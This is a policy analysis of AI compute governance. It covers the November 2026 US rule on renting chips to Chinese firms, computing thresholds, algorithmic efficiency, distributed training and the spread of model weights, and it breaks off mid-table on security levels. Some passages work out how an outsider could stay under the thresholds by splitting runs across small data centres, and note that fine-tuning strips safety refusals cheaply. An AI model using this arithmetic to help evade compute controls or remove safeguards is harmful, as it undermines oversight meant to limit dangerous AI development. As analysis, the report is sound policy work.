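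China has had more trouble making enough AI chips than designing them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The H200s stored in Hong Kong in November 2026 numbered three times that. Chinese output has probably grown since Kessler's estimate, but SMIC has had trouble expanding and demand still exceeds supply, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*. Chinese chips had also not yet matched the H200 for training.

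Chinese designers can avoid SMIC's limits by paying a foreign factory to make their chips. In 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a part made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC had made a matching chip for another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which denied any dealings with Huawei. BIS responded in January 2025 by requiring factories to treat advanced chips from unapproved designers as restricted AI chips unless they could show otherwise.

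In November 2026, BIS removed some of the ways to show otherwise for designers in China and certain other countries. TSMC then suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and generally directed them towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are several generations old.

The large Chinese companies are now moving money to domestic suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese chips. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own chip division, and ByteDance plans to spend more on its own designs and on chips from Huawei and Cambricon. In the short run, the companies will spend much of this money competing for the same limited factory capacity, though in the longer run it could pay for more capacity.

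### How renting became the main gap

A company that rents chips sends its code and data to a data centre over the internet and receives the results, which may include the weights of a finished model. Because the chips stay in the data centre, renting them did not count as an import or export until recently. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that for nearly twenty years the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that providing cloud computing was not an export.

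Chinese companies used this route soon after the first controls. The speech-recognition company iFlytek, already on an American blacklist, rented access to Nvidia A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

In October 2023, BIS extended its licence requirement to advanced chips sent anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A Chinese company could no longer freely buy these chips for its own data centre in Malaysia. But the rule did not clearly cover a Malaysian company that bought the same chips and rented them to the Chinese one.

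Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, according to the National Law Review (2026). Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told ChinaTalk that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of it served ByteDance and other Chinese companies. ByteDance was also among the largest customers of the American cloud providers Oracle and Google.

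The Biden administration tried to limit this growth in January 2025 with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips freely, China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy none, and most of the world could buy them only under conditions. This limited how many chips would be available for rent in countries such as Malaysia. The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced models.

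Small orders for the middle tier needed no licence. A customer could receive up to the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year this way. The limit was 26.9 million in total processing performance, the measure of chip power in American export rules.

After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. For eighteen months, it did not replace the rule with any control on renting chips. By then, renting had become what the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls a "path of least resistance" for buyers who could not import chips.

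In late 2026, Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, an independent Chinese advisory firm, estimated that rental provided roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Around the same time, the Institute for Progress forecast that rental would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, more than four times its figure for smuggling. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that a ban on serving Chinese customers remotely might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue in 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expected no effect on its total revenue, because other buyers were waiting for the chips.

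### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applied while BIS was still accepting comments. It covers the chips and what their owner does with them. Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, or passes one on abroad, needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. BIS decides each application on its merits.

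The companies in question have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. More than twenty countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese. The data centre's location matters little, provided it is outside the United States.

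An operator cannot stay below 12 million TPP by dividing its chips among several buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share resources and workloads as a single system, even if only a digital connection joins them. The seller may also need a licence if a customer from a permitted country uses the data centre to train models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

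A supplier selling chips to a data centre must obtain the data centre's records on who rents from it and who owns or controls those clients. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. Failing to ask therefore increases the supplier's legal risk, whereas ignorance usually reduces it.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original import. Data centres already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

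There is an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. Its scope is uncertain because, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, operators who serve such systems will also need a licence after 90 days, according to the rule's preamble.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight, shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except between certain approved parties.

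BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may restrict imports from them, require new chip licences, lower their status in the export control system, or blacklist the companies involved. Malaysia has signed no treaty on AI compute and has no duty to the United States to police its data centres, but those data centres depend on American chips. The week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister announced that the data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

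Unlike the tariffs in the climate-club models, this kind of penalty withholds a product that the other country can hardly buy elsewhere, and the United States loses few sales while demand exceeds supply. China could still retaliate. Its foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China controls the supply of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. On 24 November, however, it extended its suspension of curbs on exporting them to the United States.

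### What 12 million TPP permits

A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 or H200 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. Under the new threshold, a total TPP of 12 million, a data centre can therefore offer Chinese companies up to 757 of these chips without a licence.

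Working backwards from the threshold gives the speed of such a cluster:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, FLOP a second.

Real training runs reach only part of the top speed. At 40%, the cluster performs 3 × 10^17 FLOP a second, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 386 days.

European law uses 10^25 FLOP as a threshold for its strictest duties on AI models. The following comparison assumes 40% utilization for every cluster, although large clusters often achieve less.

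| Chips (H100 or H200) | Where the number comes from | Time for 10^25 FLOP | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 757 | Threshold of the November 2026 rule | 386 days | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| 1,699 | Yearly licence-free order under the AI Diffusion Rule | 172 days | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | H200s that several Chinese companies each received | 29 days | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | Largest American H200 allowance for one company | 3 days | 3.4 × 10^26 |

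A company that stayed within the threshold would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so the rule effectively prevents companies from training frontier models on unlicensed rented chips at a single site. They could still train smaller models, adapt existing ones, and run models that others have trained.

The result depends on how the developer trains. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP stays the same because the number of bits halves. A developer that could do nearly all its training in 8-bit arithmetic at the same 40% utilization would finish 10^25 FLOP in about 193 days. Newer chips make less difference because each uses more of the allowance, so only 333 of Nvidia's B200s fit under the threshold.

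BIS now holds that the October 2023 rule already required a licence whenever a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute. On that reading, a Chinese customer could rent 757 chips without a licence only if those chips made up no more than half of the data centre's capacity.

However, the threshold does not limit a company's total rentals worldwide, because it applies separately to data centres that are not connected. Sharing a single training run would probably connect them, so the rule restricts the size of one run more tightly than the total computing a company can rent. That total still matters for serving customers and running many smaller experiments.

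Data centres in the United States fall outside the new rule because nobody has exported their chips. The National Law Review concludes that the rule as written does not cover compute that a Chinese company rents there. However, American authorities can inspect a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Malaysia.

The threshold will be hard to enforce abroad because 757 chips are so few. With their servers and cooling, they draw about one megawatt, whereas Malaysia's new data centres account for roughly 3,000 megawatts. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. An inspector who relied on size or electricity use would miss a forbidden rental of a thousand chips, so enforcement depends on companies keeping honest customer records.

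### The dispute over legal authority

BIS describes the new control as a "logical extension" of its existing ones. It holds that American export law continues to apply to a chip after it is exported. The government may forbid certain uses of an exported product, which can include renting it to a Chinese company.

Critics answer that the customer receives a service, not a product. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity falls outside the export regulations because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. According to the law firm, the rule appears to expand BIS's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

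BIS's case that it already has power over remote access to controlled technology is weakened by its earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it that power. BIS would seem not to need the bill if it already had the power, although an agency may also want Congress to settle a doubtful point. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but it has not become law.

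BIS makes an even more contentious claim in the preamble, that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" has always covered chips whose main remote user is Chinese. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Many data centres had signed contracts believing that such rentals were lawful. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions "significant but contestable".

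The administration seems to have been divided over the rule. BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual way for an agency to present its own regulation. WilmerHale took this as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue it. A court could narrow the rule, and a later administration could stop enforcing it, as happened to the AI Diffusion Rule.

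### What export controls have and have not prevented

The best evidence that the controls work comes from the companies they target. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, warned that losing overseas compute could stretch the time between its major models from six months to more than a year. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to Southeast Asia.

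Lau was addressing investors, to whom a delay is bad news, and lenders and suppliers changed their behaviour within days. Both facts make it less likely that Lau exaggerated the harm, although companies have reasons to do so when they want a rule changed.

If a company rented a third of its compute and lost access to that third, a job that depended only on compute would take 1/(1 - 1/3), or 1.5, times as long. Moonshot's estimate of a doubling or more would fit a company that got at least half of its compute abroad. Such delays would be serious in a field where new models appear every few months, but a company that needed nine months instead of six would still finish its model.

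The controls' record before November 2026 is weaker. If the Institute for Progress was right, rental and smuggling would together have supplied about 40% of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, five years after the controls began. The controls also did not stop SMIC from making 7-nanometre chips, or Chinese companies from releasing competitive models. Alibaba launched its flagship model Qwen4-Max in the same week as the remote access rule.

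The controls failed partly because the US government applied them inconsistently. It left chip rental largely unrestricted for three years, adopted and then dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, and began licensing H200 sales while prosecuting people for smuggling the same chip. The Chinese case is therefore weak evidence of how a consistent chip regime would perform, but it does show that governments find it hard to be consistent when their own companies profit from the sales.

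It is also hard to know how far China would have got with unrestricted chips. Chinese companies might have bought millions more of them and taken the lead, or they might have spent less effort on using compute efficiently. But they were willing to pay three times the earlier price for an older Nvidia chip, which strongly suggests that domestic chips did not serve them as well.

Analysts who spoke to The Straits Times expected a significant setback for Chinese AI in the near term, followed by a stronger push for domestic chips. Strict controls help any regime built on chips by depriving outsiders of compute now, but they also undermine it by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have preferred Nvidia. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have not yet decided how much of their 2027 budgets to move, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the new rule.

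## Staying under a computing limit

Chip controls restrict what a developer can buy or rent, while a computing limit restricts what it may do with the chips it has. The limit protects people only if the size of a training run is a good guide to how dangerous the finished model will be. If developers learn to build an equally capable model with a smaller run, or with compute that the rule does not count, outsiders with few chips can build models they previously lacked the compute for.

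### What the limits count

A developer can estimate the size of a run before starting it. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion weights in August 2026. The model uses only 23 billion of them for any one token. For 18.75 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 2.7 × 10^24 reported in Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). The run needs 792 Nvidia chips for about three months. A foundation named after Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated the compute, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

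Existing laws attach duties to large training runs but set no maximum size. The EU AI Act places general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in its "systemic risk" category (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 used the same threshold, as does the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025.

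Proposed treaties set lower limits, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The draft proposes three limits on training, which the table compares with the laws.

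| Training compute | Source | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI draft | Ban on further training of an existing model |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft | Ban on training a new model |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Duties for models with "systemic risk" |
| 10^26 FLOP | California law | Duties for developers of frontier models |

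The draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP is deliberately strict. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Marin, a university project using donated chips, had a training run nearly three times the limit.

The draft would also bar anyone from keeping a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s using 8-bit numbers at 50% of their top speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At that rate, someone with an unmonitored cluster of this size could reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days and break the ban on further training of existing models.

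### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. If a given capability needs C₀ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C₀/rᵗ.

A hundredfold reduction therefore takes ln(100)/ln(r) years. If r is 3, the figure in the MIRI draft, this is 4.2 years.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later gave a higher estimate. It put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. It then estimated how much capability extra compute adds from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta had used the same methods within each family and varied the compute. Among the best models of each period, capability rose by about 0.3 units a year more than compute could explain. Achieving that extra gain through compute alone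 would have taken about six times as much compute each year, so r is about 6.

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from a factor of 1 (no improvement) to 50. One LLaMA family implies a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20. The central estimate rises to 9 when tracking the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models.

| Yearly factor r | Years to a tenfold reduction | Years to a hundredfold reduction | Compute needed after three years for what takes 10^25 FLOP today |
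|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 × 10^22 |

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 without exceeding 10^24 FLOP after one year. If they become six times as efficient, this would take about seven months. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 after 4.2 years at the slower rate or 2.6 years at the faster one. The largest unmonitored cluster that the draft allows could perform that much computation in a week. Chips also become cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.3 times a year. Combined with a threefold gain in algorithms, this cuts the cost of a given capability almost fourfold each year.

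A better algorithm also helps developers with many chips. If everyone adopts it, an outsider with a hundredth of the leader's compute still has a worse model. But the outsider eventually reaches any fixed level of capability. If algorithmic progress divides the compute needed for that level by 3 each year, the outsider reaches it 4.2 years after the leader could have. If progress divides it by 6, the delay is 2.6 years. Better algorithms therefore do little to help a weak outsider win a race, but they are a serious problem for a regime meant to keep everyone below a certain capability, especially if its members have stopped and the outsider has not.

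Developers with little compute may gain less than these figures imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the training run. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over about a decade, but for runs of 10^16 FLOP the gain might be only twentyfold. At the scale of 2023's large models, most of the improvement came from switching to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and much of the rest came from better balancing model size against training data.

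This finding is only limited reassurance for a regime. A single H100 performs 10^16 operations in about ten seconds, and a state with a thousand H100s works at a scale far closer to the frontier. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether r is the same at every scale, so they assumed that it is.

### Compute spent after initial training

Initial training on text is only part of what makes a current model capable. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Developers can then use more compute on each query by letting the model reason at length before it answers. Models built this way are called reasoning models.

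Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Every model that set a new record in their data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. This suggests that the new methods matter, but the speedup came some months before reasoning models became common, and the same test detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

A limit that covered only initial training would miss all of this. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether to count later compute. California's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its 10^26 threshold. The MIRI draft has its separate limit of 10^23 because the weights of many powerful models are already public. Nobody can stop people from running those models, but Scher and colleagues think a regime could stop large changes to them.

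Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into producing attempts rather than adjusting weights, so counting it correctly takes some care. In 2025, Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-2 using more than 800 machines in different places. The machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those adjusting the weights, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A rule that counted only the compute used to adjust weights would have recorded a fifth of the total.

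This kind of training also suits an outsider whose chips are scattered. The machines producing attempts can use a copy of the model that is a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for one another. They still need the latest weights occasionally, but slow connections delay this training much less than they delay initial training.

Compute spent on using a model is harder to regulate than compute spent on training one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft focuses on training and that controls on use would be more invasive. They want a halt before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, because after that a regime would have to control both training and use. An outsider with few chips gains less from compute spent on use than one with many, since it must spend that compute again on every question. But it can divide the questions among unconnected data centres,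 each below the American rental threshold.

### Training over several sites

Developers normally train a model in one place because the chips exchange large amounts of data after every step. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculated that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a training method described in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps and then sends only the total change in the weights. A central program combines these changes and sends the same updated model back to every site. Developers can shrink the messages further by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes.

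Splitting training across sites wastes some compute. Using eight sites instead of one lowers model quality about as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result.

In the table, the compute figures come from the formula given earlier.

| Run over the internet | Weights | Tokens | Training compute |
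|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 |

Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could help train Covenant-72B, and a blockchain system rewarded useful contributions. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that up to 20 participants at a time trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so communication took up 5.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, it had taken up about 18%. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained on almost twice as much text.

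The Orion-100B project tested a way to include people with much less equipment. Its developers trained three copies of the model, splitting each among 16 computers with a single older A100 chip apiece. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that training ran at about 65% of the speed of an ordinary data centre. The developers stopped after two days to save money, so the run demonstrated the technique but did not produce a useful model.

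The number of weights is a poor measure of how much compute these projects use. 0G Labs (2026) claims the record for a model with 107 billion weights, which it trained in July 2025 with a method that *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes. But Orion-100B also has more weights than Covenant-72B, yet it used about a seven-hundredth of the compute. In June 2026, the start-up Pluralis trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion weights, on thousands of mixed chips, some of them in gaming computers, according to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026).

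In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. The compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up after five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that internet projects can gather enough chips to do so this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have completed a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

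A project can exceed a treaty's limit long before it reaches the frontier. A training run using slightly more than twice the compute of Covenant-72B would exceed 10^24 FLOP, and a network as large as Folding@home would pass the European threshold too. Epoch AI concludes that such projects limit the range of models that a government can regulate by watching large data centres.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes these community projects from companies that spread a run over their own data centres. Companies with many chips have good reason to divide a run, because doing so can keep more of the chips working when some fail. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google's researchers simulated training on 2.4 million chips, a scale at which some chip is always failing. The chips did useful work 40% of the time as a single system and 86%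 of the time when divided into 16 independent groups. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google's method has also been used to train a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions.

Splitting a training run across data centres would mainly help an outsider state combine chips that it already has or can rent in small lots. Eight data centres that each rented out 757 H100s, the most that the American remote access rule lets Chinese companies use without a licence, could together perform 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Because splitting the run makes it less efficient, this would be equivalent to about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a single data centre. Linking the eight for one run would require a licence, but the authorities could enforce that only if they discovered the link. A state with only 757 chips in total would gain nothing from splitting a run.

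### Ways to strengthen a limit

A regime can lower its limit as algorithms improve. Scholefield and colleagues review one proposal that would have members meet at least once a year to revise the limit. Other researchers recommend a review every couple of months. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

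Lowering the limit brings ever smaller projects under the rules. If r is 3, the 10^24 limit would have to fall to about 10^22 within four years to stop the same models. The cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years, or in about a year and a half if r is 6. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. Members would also give up more each year than a state that never joined.

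Inspectors can enforce a limit on cluster size without an honest count of FLOP, but they have to find the clusters. Scher and colleagues expect this to be easy for sites with 100,000 chips, probably easy for 10,000, uncertain for 1,000 and quite difficult below 100. Eight clusters of 16 H100s, worth about $4 million in total, could pass 10^24 FLOP in 100 days if their owner linked them over the internet. The draft agreement forbids this by counting chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are. To enforce that rule, inspectors would still have to search for very small sites, and they would have no right to enter sites in states outside the agreement.

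A government could instead regulate companies according to their total spending on AI. Such a rule would cover reinforcement learning, heavy use of a finished model and many small runs, without counting each separately. California's law partly takes this approach by placing its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But this approach can miss a new company with an efficient method, a state laboratory with no revenue, or a volunteer network with no owner.

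The most drastic measure in the MIRI draft is a restriction on research itself. The draft's supporters argue that a limit on compute cannot last while algorithms improve. Steady progress gives warning, but a single discovery can equal years of it. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A method unlike today's might need very few chips. The draft would therefore allow runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list, and governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, gathering intelligence and protecting whistleblowers.

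Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea". Members would lose scientific freedom and some useful technology, and governments would have to keep track of thousands or tens of thousands of researchers. The restrictions might also slow outsiders, who now learn much from work published in the leading countries. The size of this effect depends on how many of the next improvements would have come from laboratories inside the regime, and on whether outsiders have enough chips to find and test their own.

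## Model weights, model outputs and researchers that cross the boundary

An outsider doesn't need a large training run if it can get the weights of a model that somebody else has trained. Chip controls and computing limits restrict training, but they don't stop anyone who has the finished weights from copying them at almost no cost. Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, has at least 2 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). At one byte each, 2 trillion weights take up 2 terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about four and a half hours.

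A single leaked copy of a model's weights can supply every outsider, and nobody can recall it, so a laboratory that stops nine out of ten attempts to copy its weights has still lost them. Partial enforcement is more effective for chips, because a customs service that stops nine out of ten smuggled chips leaves outsiders with a tenth of the compute they tried to buy. The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that hold the weights. If 20 organisations each have an independent 2% chance a year of losing their copy, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 33%.

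### What an outsider can and cannot do with weights

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A user can round each weight to half a byte, usually with a small loss of quality, so a model with 2 trillion weights takes up one terabyte. It would fit on sixteen H100s, which have 1.28 terabytes of memory between them. Sixteen H100s is the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave outside monitored facilities, so someone could run a model of this size without inspectors noticing. The cluster would serve few users at a time, and a state that wanted to run thousands of copies at once would still need thousands of chips.

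Whoever holds the weights can also change the model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough. Under European guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant, and Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes too little compute to count as significant.

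A model's weights don't give their holder the means to build the next model, which takes thousands of chips, training data, code and people who know how to keep a large training run going. Gomes argues that a country that can run someone else's model cheaply can't necessarily train its own.

The separation is incomplete, because a capable model can do some of the work of developing its successor. The Chinese company MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check its internal software, according to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). An outsider with the weights of such a model could use it the same way, and no supplier could cut off access. Weights therefore make up for a shortage of skilled people better than for a shortage of chips.

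### Open release

The easiest way to get weights is to download them. How much an outsider gains from this depends on how far the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted back from the day each model's weights became public to the first day a closed model on public sale had matched its score. The scores come from an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time.

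| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed since its release. It led the open-weight models with a score of 337, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model on sale. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

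Other measures give a wider gap. Epoch AI, which uses its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the secret tests are probably a better measure of how well a model handles unfamiliar problems. All these figures leave out models that laboratories have built but not released, so an open-weight model three months behind the best released model may be much further behind the best model in existence.

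For some dangerous skills, the lag may be so short that a laboratory's decision to withhold a model does little to keep the skill from spreading. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.AI, could build complete tools for breaking into computers about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recounts this in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and adds that anyone could strip the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in compute. The comparison comes from a competitor of Zhipu, and NIST, the US standards agency, made only the narrower claim that Zhipu's model was the most capable open-weight model to date for cyber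 operations.

Companies inside a regime also use models from developers outside it. The two committees spent seven months investigating American companies that use Chinese models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The committees found that the companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. In August 2026, 60% of American requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that directs queries to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter cannot count models that companies run on their own machines, so actual use may be higher.

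The committees compare this with the Huawei telephone equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove, and expect AI models to be harder to trace because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. Uren found the committees vague about the specific security risks and thought the greater danger was commercial, because American laboratories might be unable to compete. A treaty that required members to keep out models that non-members had trained in defiance of its limits would be hard to enforce, because customs officers would have nothing to inspect and many of the members' own companies would have a reason to oppose the ban. Publicity can still change behaviour. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

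### Theft

Theft could give an outsider a model that its developer never meant to release, and remove the whole lag at once. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described 38 ways of attacking a laboratory to get its weights and proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
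|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
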